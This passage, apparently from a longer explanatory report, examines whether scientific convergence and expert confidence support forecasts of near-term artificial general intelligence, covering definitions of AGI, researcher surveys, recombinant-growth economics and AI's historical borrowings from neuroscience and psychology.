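# Converging Sciences, the Pace of AI Progress, and Expert Confidence in Near-Term Machine Intelligence

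## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Early systems each did one such task, while current general-purpose models do many, though unevenly. Researchers have long asked when a machine will do nearly all of these tasks as well as a person, and governments, investors and laboratories now plan around forecasts of that date.

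People who expect the date to come soon often give two reasons. Several sciences are coming together and speeding AI up, they say, and the experts are confident. Each reason takes one sentence to state, but between them they contain six separate claims:

1. Scientific fields relevant to intelligence are converging.
2. Convergence speeds up AI research.
3. AI progress is accelerating.
4. Convergence is a main cause of the acceleration.
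5. Experts are confident that machine intelligence is near.
6. Their confidence is good evidence that it is near.

In this argument, convergence means that separate fields come to share ideas, tools or problems, so that advances in one help the others. For example, genetics and speech engineering would have converged if both needed to find patterns in long sequences and a better method from either field worked immediately in the other. Increased activity in both fields during the same decade would not be enough to count as convergence.

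### Two arguments for one conclusion

Premises 1 to 4 form an argument about causes. A reader can assess it from the history of science and the measured pace of AI, without expert forecasts. Premises 5 and 6 form an argument from testimony, which can persuade someone who doesn't know why the experts hold their views.

The claim about convergence and the claim about expert confidence can each fail without the other. If historians showed that AI has taken nothing useful from its neighbouring sciences for thirty years, premises 1, 2 and 4 would fail, but the experts might still be right, since they could be relying on something else, such as growing budgets for computer chips. If a check of old forecasts showed no relation between how sure AI researchers were and what then happened, premise 6 would fail, but the claim about convergence would be unaffected.

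The two arguments can still rely on the same evidence. If researchers are confident because they have heard that the sciences are converging, a reader who treats their confidence as a separate reason counts the same evidence twice. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of it agree. Expert opinion is independent of the convergence argument only to the extent that the experts have other grounds for their confidence.

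Under the same guidance, authors should judge a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. This matters for the first four premises because they form a chain, and the doubts about each one accumulate. If a reader gives premise 1 an 80% chance, and each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This reader finds every step convincing but should still think it more likely than not that at least one premise is false.

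The conclusion may still hold if a link in the chain fails, though, because premise 3 supports an earlier date whatever causes the acceleration. Premise 4 would add a reason to expect the acceleration to last or to stop, since a rise that comes from spending ends when the money runs out, while one that comes from shared ideas may continue. Progress could also accelerate for other reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, finds it plausible that progress will accelerate once AI systems automate research and development, with each generation helping to build the next. If that happened, premise 3 would be true and premise 4 could easily be false.

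Acceleration is also different from speed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider three courses plausible for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Fast, steady progress, the second case, could reach human level within a few years if human level is close, while accelerating progress could take many decades if human level is far away. None of the first four premises includes an estimate of how much remains to be done, so anyone who wants to derive a date from them has to supply one.

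### What is supposed to arrive

Most forecasters call what they are forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. A single such system could close a firm's monthly accounts, review its contracts and survey the chemistry literature for its laboratory, all about as well as the people who now do these jobs. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines AGI in nearly the same way, giving the range as "the vast majority of intellectual tasks".

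According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gubrud's 1997 definition among its rivals. That definition covers systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

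Later authors have set quite different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines a minimal AGI as having roughly the ability of the median human on cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests them with adapted versions of the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Shah and colleagues use a level that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI writes of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a purely financial test, which requires systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

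An invented case shows how the definition of AGI can change a forecast by decades. Ana, who designs industrial robots, thinks there is an even chance that by 2032 some AI system will pass every test of reasoning, memory and perception that a well-educated adult can pass. She also thinks that robot hands will stay clumsy and expensive, and that machines won't be able to run a shipyard, from the welding to the night repairs, until about 2065. When asked when AGI will come, she tells a journalist who uses the definition in *A Definition of AGI* 2032, and one who uses Gubrud's wording 2065. Both answers reflect the same beliefs, but a reader who saw the dates without the definitions would take them for a disagreement of 33 years.

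Forecasters who share a definition of AGI can also give different dates because they have different events in mind. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. They cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, but warn that software can spread far faster than electric motors did. They also do not think that clearer definitions would end the argument, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the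 same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

### The two targets in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about two targets that it defines itself. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later surveys, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For example, HLMI requires that a machine be able to wire a new house better than an electrician and for less money, even if no builder ever buys one.

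That is in most ways a higher bar than AGI, because it includes physical work, takes cost into account, and requires machines to beat people rather than just match them. It is lower in one respect, because a large collection of specialised machines that together covered every task would satisfy the wording even if none of them were general.

The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom defined it as systems able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked about that same level. "Most professions" is very different from "every task", so two surveys' dates for HLMI can refer to different levels of ability.

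The second AI Impacts target is full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For example, the HLMI question covers a surgeon's incision, suture and talk with the patient's family as separate tasks, while the labour question covers the surgeon's whole job.

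As defined, the two targets are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues reason that machines able to do every task could presumably do every job, or come close, yet their respondents put the second target much later than the first, and the authors do not know why. In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, contrary to the question's wording. This misreading is easy to make, and even Sarma and colleagues, who are careful about definitions elsewhere, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

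### Dates and measures

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A useful one gives probabilities by year. One forecaster might say 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090, while another might say 10% by 2043, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2047. If both said only "My timeline is 2045", they would leave out most of this information. The first thinks a government should be ready by 2030 for something that the second thinks it can almost ignore until the 2040s.

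Grace and colleagues collect timelines in this form. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities and supply a year for each, and the other half receive three years and supply a probability for each. They then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and average the curves.

Premise 3 depends on a different kind of measure, one of what AI systems can do now. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A model that solves 400 of a benchmark's 500 mathematics problems, for example, scores 80%. Sarma and colleagues note that benchmarks become less useful over time because test questions leak into training data and scores approach the maximum. The second problem matters a good deal for claims about acceleration, because a model family that rises from 50% to 90% in one year cannot gain another 40 points in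 the next, however fast the underlying ability is growing. The claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, then 10,000 chips running for 100 days do about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. People often confuse this total with operations *per second*, which measure the speed of the hardware. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. If last year's method needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations to score 80% on the mathematics benchmark and this year's needs 10<sup>24</sup>, the methods have become ten times as efficient. A developer who also uses ten times as many operations gets a hundredfold increase in what *From AGI to ASI* calls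 effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms.

We can use these terms to test premise 4. Ideas borrowed from other sciences should show up mainly as algorithmic progress, while larger budgets show up as training compute. This division is rough, because physics and materials science also help make chips cheaper, and a new method may come from AI research alone. Still, if nearly all of the gain came from buying more chips, premise 4 would be hard to defend.

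### Three things called "confidence"

Premises 5 and 6 both turn on the word "confidence", which has at least three meanings in this debate.

Confidence can mean one person's certainty. A researcher who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2035 is confident in this sense, and so is a sceptic who gives it 2%.

Confidence can also mean agreement among experts, which is different from how certain each expert is. If ten researchers each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, they agree perfectly, but each is as unsure as possible about whether it will arrive by then. If five say 99% and the other five say 1%, each is nearly certain, but the group is sharply divided. The average is 50% in both cases, so readers can't tell from the average alone which kind of group produced it.

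Another term is the strength of the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues had IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. The panel's official "confidence" level combines those two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability, which IPCC authors express on a separate scale. Experts can agree closely on thin evidence, and the scheme records this as high agreement and limited evidence.

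(Statisticians have a fourth use. A "confidence interval" around a survey average describes how precisely the survey has located the average respondent. Grace and colleagues caution that the interval in their 2023 survey is narrower than the one before because more people answered, and not because the answers had moved closer together.)

Premise 5 concerns the first or second meaning, and premise 6 needs the third. Moving from one to the other requires some reason to think that these people tend to be right when they are certain. The usual test is calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions and the event follows on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it follows on only forty, the forecaster is overconfident. Nobody can run this test for AGI itself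 yet because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, experts have no track record on that prediction. Anyone who defends premise 6 has to argue from forecasts of lesser developments. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack the general skills that forecasting takes.

Agreement among experts needs a similar check before it counts as evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that a group tends to converge on an expressed view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each member write down a private estimate before discussion begins. Agreement among ten AI researchers on a date would be much stronger evidence if they had reached it separately than if they had all read the same essay.

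## How a meeting of fields could speed up AI research

Premise 2 is that convergence speeds up AI research. People who say this often don't explain how it would happen, and the word "convergence" makes the explanation easy to skip because it can refer to at least four different developments. Each would affect the pace of research differently, and one barely counts as convergence.

### Four senses of convergence

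The simplest way for another field to speed up AI research is to lend it an idea. For example, experiments on conditioning in animals inspired temporal difference learning, a method in which a program corrects each prediction of future reward against its next prediction, according to *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), a post from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Once AI researchers had the method, they could develop it without returning to the animal research. A borrowed idea therefore gives AI research a one-time boost, and research stays faster only if researchers keep borrowing.

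Fields can also depend on a shared tool, such as a method or an instrument. Neuroscientists now train an artificial neural network on a task and use it as a model of the brain region that does the same task in an animal. These neuroscientists benefit whenever an AI laboratory finds a better way to train networks. A shared tool links the pace of two fields for as long as both use it, though it may help one far more than the other.

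Two fields merge when they share students, journals and open problems, until nobody can say which field a researcher belongs to. Stanford HAI says that many AI practitioners in earlier decades had studied neuroscience and psychology closely. If that is less common now, as the wording implies, AI and brain science have moved further from a merger even as they exchanged ideas.

People also use "convergence" to mean that several independent inputs are improving at once. Suppose AI performance is the product of three inputs, chips, data and training methods, and each improves 20% a year for its own reasons. Performance then grows about 73% a year (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). That rate is fast but constant, and no field has helped any other. If performance instead depends only on the scarcest input, improvements in the other two do nothing until that one catches up.

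### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, is the best-known advocate of convergence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes "convergent, exponential technological trends": computing power is getting cheaper, scientists understand human biology better, and engineers can build at far smaller scales. He expects these trends to culminate around 2045 in what he calls the Singularity, when people will connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times.

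Ray Kurzweil attributes the pace of progress to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous ones. His main evidence is a graph of how much computation a dollar has bought since 1939, adjusted for inflation, which is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the eighteen years or so after he published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, that amount grew about 11,200 times, doubling every sixteen months on average. He adds that the trend began long before the transistor and should outlast it. The cost of sequencing a human genome has meanwhile fallen by about 99.997%.

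These numbers are impressive, but they support premise 2 less than they seem to. Although Kurzweil calls the trend acceleration, a straight line on a logarithmic scale means fast, steady growth at a constant percentage rate.

Kurzweil's mechanism also operates inside a single field, because computers help engineers make better computers. He lists biology and small-scale engineering as other areas of rapid change. This is again a coincidence of independent inputs, except that he thinks computing drives the others. He writes that cheaper computation will directly or indirectly enable almost all the breakthroughs he discusses. If so, biology and AI are speeding up together because both use computers. He does describe neural networks contributing to medicine by simulating biology, but premise 2 needs other fields to help AI. He could be right about all of this, and about the date, even if genetics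 and nanotechnology have not done much for AI.

### What neuroscience might still have to give

Stanford HAI's argument fits premise 2 better because it concerns how other fields help AI. The post lists about a dozen ideas that AI took from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics, starting with the neural network, and argues that AI still has a good deal to learn from them.

Much of the argument rests on how much more data and energy machines needed than people in 2018. One speech recognition system had trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech. A person who listened to someone reading aloud for two hours a day would need 16 years to hear that much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that beat human masters at the board game Go, had played 4.9 million games against itself. A person would have to play 450 games a day for 30 years to match that. A dataset for teaching machines to answer questions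 about pictures contained around 10 million answers, which would take 274 years to get through at 100 a day. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while supercomputers use megawatts.

Stanford HAI suggests several places to look for what makes the difference. One is the credit assignment problem. When a tennis player hits a bad shot, the brain has to work out which of its 100 trillion connections between neurons to change. AI systems solve their version of this problem with backpropagation, which carries the error backwards through every layer of the network. The brain must use local rules, in which each connection adjusts itself using only the signals that reach it. Nobody knows what those rules are. If neuroscientists found them, engineers might be able to build chips whose parts all learn in parallel, without the data movement that backpropagation requires. Other candidates are the chemistry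 inside each connection, which most artificial networks reduce to a single number, and the brain's division into specialised parts.

Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, but AI researchers might learn how to achieve it from brain science, discover it themselves, or manage without it. Progress since 2018 gives some reason to think they can get a long way without it. The post described training networks from a blank slate as likely "an infeasible path towards more general human-like intelligence". By 2024 Kurzweil could cite GPT-4 and Gemini, general-purpose models that turn ordinary language into computer code. Developers train models of this sort from random starting values on enormous amounts of text. These models may still fall short of what the post meant by human-like intelligence, but the approach went much further than its author expected, by using more data rather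 than by closing the gap in efficiency.

### How much of the brain AI needs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that AI can go ahead with a small part of a full understanding of the human brain. Many neuroscientists regard that full understanding as a project for centuries, so if AI had to wait for it, there would be reason to expect machine intelligence late.

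He begins with reasons to think the brain is even harder to understand than it looks. In 1996 Adrian Thompson published an experiment in which he had evolved an electronic circuit, by a process like natural selection, instead of designing it. The circuit had only 37 logic gates and did a job that seemed impossible with so few. It turned out to exploit its parts in ways no engineer would choose. Some transistors did not act as on-off switches, components affected each other through stray electrical coupling, and the circuit behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects evolution to have used neurons in the same opportunistic way. He quotes a history of neuroscience on a cluster of a few dozen neurons in the lobster, which scientists have studied for decades and whose wiring they know completely, yet they still cannot fully explain how it works. (He says that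 he has not checked the history's sources.)

However, those lobster neurons produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can write in a single line of Python. Byrnes generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why it helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. However complicated the biological mechanism is, the useful part of what it does has to be fairly simple, because it exists to exploit some regularity in the animal's world.

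He thinks this holds for the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting and choosing actions. He is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates the instincts. If an instinct helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, there would be no simple explanation of what it is for.

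Byrnes also draws the odd conclusion that the key principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. A commenter objected that "key principles" must mean different things for the human and the worm. Byrnes in effect grants this in a clarification in the post. It is feasible to explain how a nervous system produces one known set of behaviours, but not to recover everything that evolution built it to do. This makes the comparison less startling, but the argument still holds because an AI developer only wants the behaviours.

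Another commenter thought that machines would eventually need brain-like chips to run at a competitive cost. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity bill matched his local minimum wage. If a brain uses 20 watts, that computer would draw 200 kilowatts.

He predicts that today's vague understanding of the neocortex will grow into AGI in perhaps a few decades, but he calls this forecast a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many people who know more than he does disagree. His argument does not depend on the forecast, and I think the argument's main effect on premise 2 is easy to miss.

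If AI needs only a few high-level principles from the brain, faster progress on individual neurons will not speed it up much, though slow progress will not hold it back. A complete wiring diagram of the human brain would be a major advance for neuroscience but might do little for AI. An engineer could also write the one-line program without studying a lobster. Byrnes allows for this by using "brain-inspired" to mean copying *or reinventing* the brain's algorithms, since reinventing one does not require neuroscience. Neuroscience would speed up AI most where a function is simple to write down but no engineer has thought of it.

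### Counting the combinations

Economists have studied the general question of whether a larger stock of ideas makes new ones come faster. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models invention as the crossing of existing ideas, the way an agricultural station crosses plant varieties.

The model starts with the number of possible pairs of ideas. Each of *n* ideas can pair with *n* − 1 others, and pairing A with B is the same as pairing B with A, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten fields make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of fields more than quadruples the number of possible pairs.

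New ideas that come from pairing old ones can also be paired in later rounds. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are good, inventors gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield about 61 more good ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds, then accelerates sharply, with each round producing so many ideas that the previous stock is negligible by comparison.

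The model would strongly support premise 2 if it didn't also include the cost of testing pairs. The essay supposes that each test costs $1 million. The fifth round has 1.6 million new pairs, which the United States could test with less than a tenth of its 2020 output of $21 trillion. The sixth has 153 million, which would take about seven times the country's entire output. From then on, the number of untried pairs makes no difference, because inventors will never get through them. Weitzman's main conclusion is that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones limits growth.

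In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) restate the model in a form that shows exactly when extra pairs help. Suppose a research budget *R* is spread evenly over *H* untested pairs. Each pair succeeds with probability π(*R*/*H*), which rises with the money spent on that pair, but at a decreasing rate. The expected number of successes is *H* × π(*R*/*H*). As *H* grows very large, this approaches a fixed multiple of *R*, so adding more pairs makes little further difference.

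If we assume that π(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), a pair that receives one unit of money has an even chance of success. With a budget of 100 units, going from 45 pairs to 190 raises the expected successes from 31 to 66. With a budget of 10 units, it raises them only from 8.2 to 9.5. A well-funded field that has run short of ideas therefore gains a great deal from combining its ideas with those of neighbouring fields, while a field with more ideas than it can test gains very little. An AI laboratory whose researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments is in the second position, because they would also have to wait to test a new idea from neuroscience.

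### When only the best combination counts

Good ideas differ in value, which a count of successes ignores. A laboratory that has tried ten ways to train a model uses the one that worked best. Charles Jones (2021) builds on this observation in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treating each combination as a recipe whose value is a random draw and asking how good the best recipe is after *K* draws. Most combinations will be worthless, like chicken ice cream, an example Jones uses that is attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

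The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. The best of *K* draws lies near the value that only one draw in *K* would exceed. The less rare very high values are, the faster that point rises as *K* grows.

Suppose researchers test every pair, first among 10 fields and then among 20. The table gives the expected value of the best pair for three standard distributions. The units differ by row, so only the last column is comparable across rows.

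| Distribution of values | Best of 45 pairs | Best of 190 pairs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 24% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 4.39 | 5.83 | 33% |
| Pareto (exponent 2, minimum 1) | 11.9 | 24.4 | 105% |

If the values of pairs follow an exponential distribution, four times as many pairs make the best one only a third better. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, the best pair about doubles in value. The difference widens if fields keep joining. Going from 20 fields to 40 raises the best pair's value by another 24% under the exponential distribution, while under the Pareto it doubles again.

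It would be useful to know which row describes AI. The few enormously important ideas that people remember from the field's history don't show that it is the Pareto row, because people would remember the winners under any distribution. Telling the distributions apart would also require the values of the ordinary ideas and the failures, which laboratories have little reason to publish.

Jones goes beyond pairs and lets a recipe include any number of ingredients, so *N* ingredients make 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes. Ten fields then give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give 1,048,576. The best draw from an exponential distribution rises from 7.5 to 14.4, nearly double, even without a heavy tail. His central result is that ordinary thin-tailed distributions produce steady exponential growth when the number of recipes grows this quickly.

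The result is good news for convergence only if researchers can evaluate a million recipes. In Jones's model they work through *ingredients*, and each new ingredient brings all of its recipes with it. The essay on psychohistory describes researchers as sorting the possibilities for free, then spending money to develop the promising ones. It compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations never came to mind. If sorting also costs money, progress in this model slows down, so the pace depends heavily on whether a good researcher can tell that a combination is hopeless without trying it.

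Even on Jones's assumptions, when values follow an exponential distribution, growth is steady and its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Growth speeds up if values follow a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail. With a thinner tail than the exponential, such as that of the Gompertz distribution, even 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes bring only a constant absolute gain each year. Recombination can therefore produce progress that accelerates, holds steady or slows in percentage terms.

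Drug patents provide some direct evidence that recombination matters in practice. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) studied patented anti-allergic drugs, which chemists can break down into standard parts called functional groups. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups and 13% introduced a group that no earlier drug had used. More than half of the recombinations included a group that was new to the firm and had been pioneered by another. In Teng's model of the industry, shutting off recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

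That last result comes from the model, not from observing an industry that stopped recombining. The ingredients are all chemical groups that any medicinal chemist would recognise, so the study shows how much a field can gain from recombining its own parts but provides little evidence about meetings between distant fields. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew a stronger stock market response and more citations. An idea from outside AI might likewise be rare but worth more than another rearrangement of what AI researchers already have.

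### The burden of knowledge

None of these models accounts for the effort it takes one person to learn two ideas. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that this effort is large and growing, because innovators have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, but those who specialise more need more colleagues.

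Jones found all three responses in American patent records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and it rose in each of 36 technology categories. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. The age figures are the weakest, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. The team sizes come from the full set of 2.1 million patents.

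The microprocessor is one example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to one account that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

This complicates premise 2, because there is more to learn as the number of relevant fields grows. A team can cover 20 fields with 20 specialists, but those specialists form 190 pairs who may need to explain their work to each other. The number of these pairs grows as fast as the number of opportunities to combine fields.

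But the burden depends on the kind of convergence. To borrow an idea from another field, somebody has to understand both fields well enough to use it in the new one. Shared tools can reduce the burden, since a student who learns to train neural networks for AI has also learned part of a neuroscientist's trade. Software may also help. The essay on psychohistory describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which AI speeds up innovation by showing researchers relevant work that they would not have found. They doubt that any machine could search all the combinations of ideas, because 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. A machine that found even a few more good combinations would still help, but that gain would come from AI research automation rather than from convergence.

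### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measure this difficulty by treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Across many industries, products and firms, they find that the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. Their leading example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

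Kurzweil treats Moore's Law as one example of accelerating returns, in which technology improves itself. Better computers surely helped engineers design the next generation. But the researchers in Bloom's count had that help and each doubling still took more of them, so the steady trend also required a great many more people.

Several replies dispute what Bloom's findings mean. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending rose. Firms that patented more still grew faster in productivity, by a fairly steady margin, but average growth after allowing for patents fell. A 2025 version of the paper reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which counts against the objection that firms were patenting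 more trivial ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to speed up research by adding researchers, human or artificial. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that the remedy for slow growth is more and better researchers if Bloom is right. If Fort and colleagues are right, something else may be holding growth back, and adding researchers would do less for the economy.

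For AI research itself, Bloom's chip example seems to me the more relevant evidence.

The density of a chip is a technical quantity that does not depend on whether the product sells. The same is true of a benchmark score, so markets cannot explain a rise in the effort behind it.

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the pace of progress depends on the balance. On this view, people have mostly improved faster than ideas have become harder to find, with the slower growth of the last fifty years as an exception. Convergence would be one way researchers get better at finding ideas. If so, it could contribute to AI research without visibly accelerating it, because ideas from neighbouring sciences might only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

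## What AI has taken from other sciences

The model of the nerve cell behind today's neural networks dates from 1943, twelve years before anyone wrote of "artificial intelligence". AI has borrowed from other sciences ever since, and people who believe premise 1, that the fields relevant to intelligence are converging, usually point to this borrowing. The famous cases show that AI has taken ideas from other sciences, but citation records are needed to tell whether it is taking more of them over time.

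It also matters whether AI researchers would have found the method about as soon without the outside idea. Nobody can test this directly, but it helps to know whether someone reached the same method in another way and whether current systems still use it.

### The neuron and the visual cortex

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts saw that a nerve cell, which either fires or stays silent, resembles a statement that is either true or false. Their model neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both are on, which is the logical "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of such units that could learn by changing the strengths of its connections after each mistake. *The Computational Lens*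 (2023) lists the perceptron first among the AI designs that came from biology.

A perceptron with one trainable layer can't learn much. Researchers had no widely used way to train several layers until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986. Backpropagation can't train threshold units, because a slight change in a connection usually leaves their output, and so the error, unchanged. To train several layers this way, engineers had to replace these units, which were inspired by the all-or-nothing firing of neurons, with ones that respond gradually.

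AI has kept the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections. Statisticians had fitted weighted sums to data since the nineteenth century, so little about the single unit comes from biology. The idea of feeding thousands of these units into one another is harder to trace to any source other than the brain.

Convolutional networks grew out of research on cat vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view. They later described other cells that respond to the same edge anywhere in a larger area. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima modeled both kinds of cell in alternating layers of a neural network he called the neocognitron. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten zip codes.

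A convolutional network slides one small detector across the whole image. A 5-by-5-pixel detector fits in 576 positions on a 28-by-28-pixel image, but the network learns only 25 connection strengths for it. If each position had its own unit, connected to every pixel, the network would have to learn 451,584. The cortex has no known way to copy one cell's connections to all the others, so this reduction came from engineers.

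AI researchers might have invented convolutional networks without neuroscientists' studies of cats, since a handwritten digit is the same digit wherever it appears in an image. The idea borrowed from neuroscience reduced the amount of training data needed, but it turned out to be unnecessary with enough data. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has very little built-in knowledge of how images work. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million.

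### Conditioning and dopamine

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from surprise. When food follows a bell, the animal adjusts its expectation by some fraction of the gap between the food it expected and the food it got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, extended this idea so that predictions could also improve during a trial. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out fully in 1988, the program corrects itself by this error (leaving out a discount for delay):

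error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method in a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and was soon nearly as good as the best human players.

The idea then went back to neuroscience. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys, and in 1997 he and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, argued that the neurons' firing matches the error in the equation. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so when the juice arrives the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the cells fire. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light raises its prediction from 0 to 1. The error at that moment is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the cells now fire at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the cells don't react. If the juice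 fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the firing drops below its resting rate.

Of the borrowings described here, this one best fits the full definition of convergence, because an advance in AI helped explain the animals that had inspired it. AI could still have made the advance without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of one position towards its evaluation of later ones. Richard Bellman had already published an equation for planning in stages that links the value of each state to the value of the next.

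### Two loans from physics

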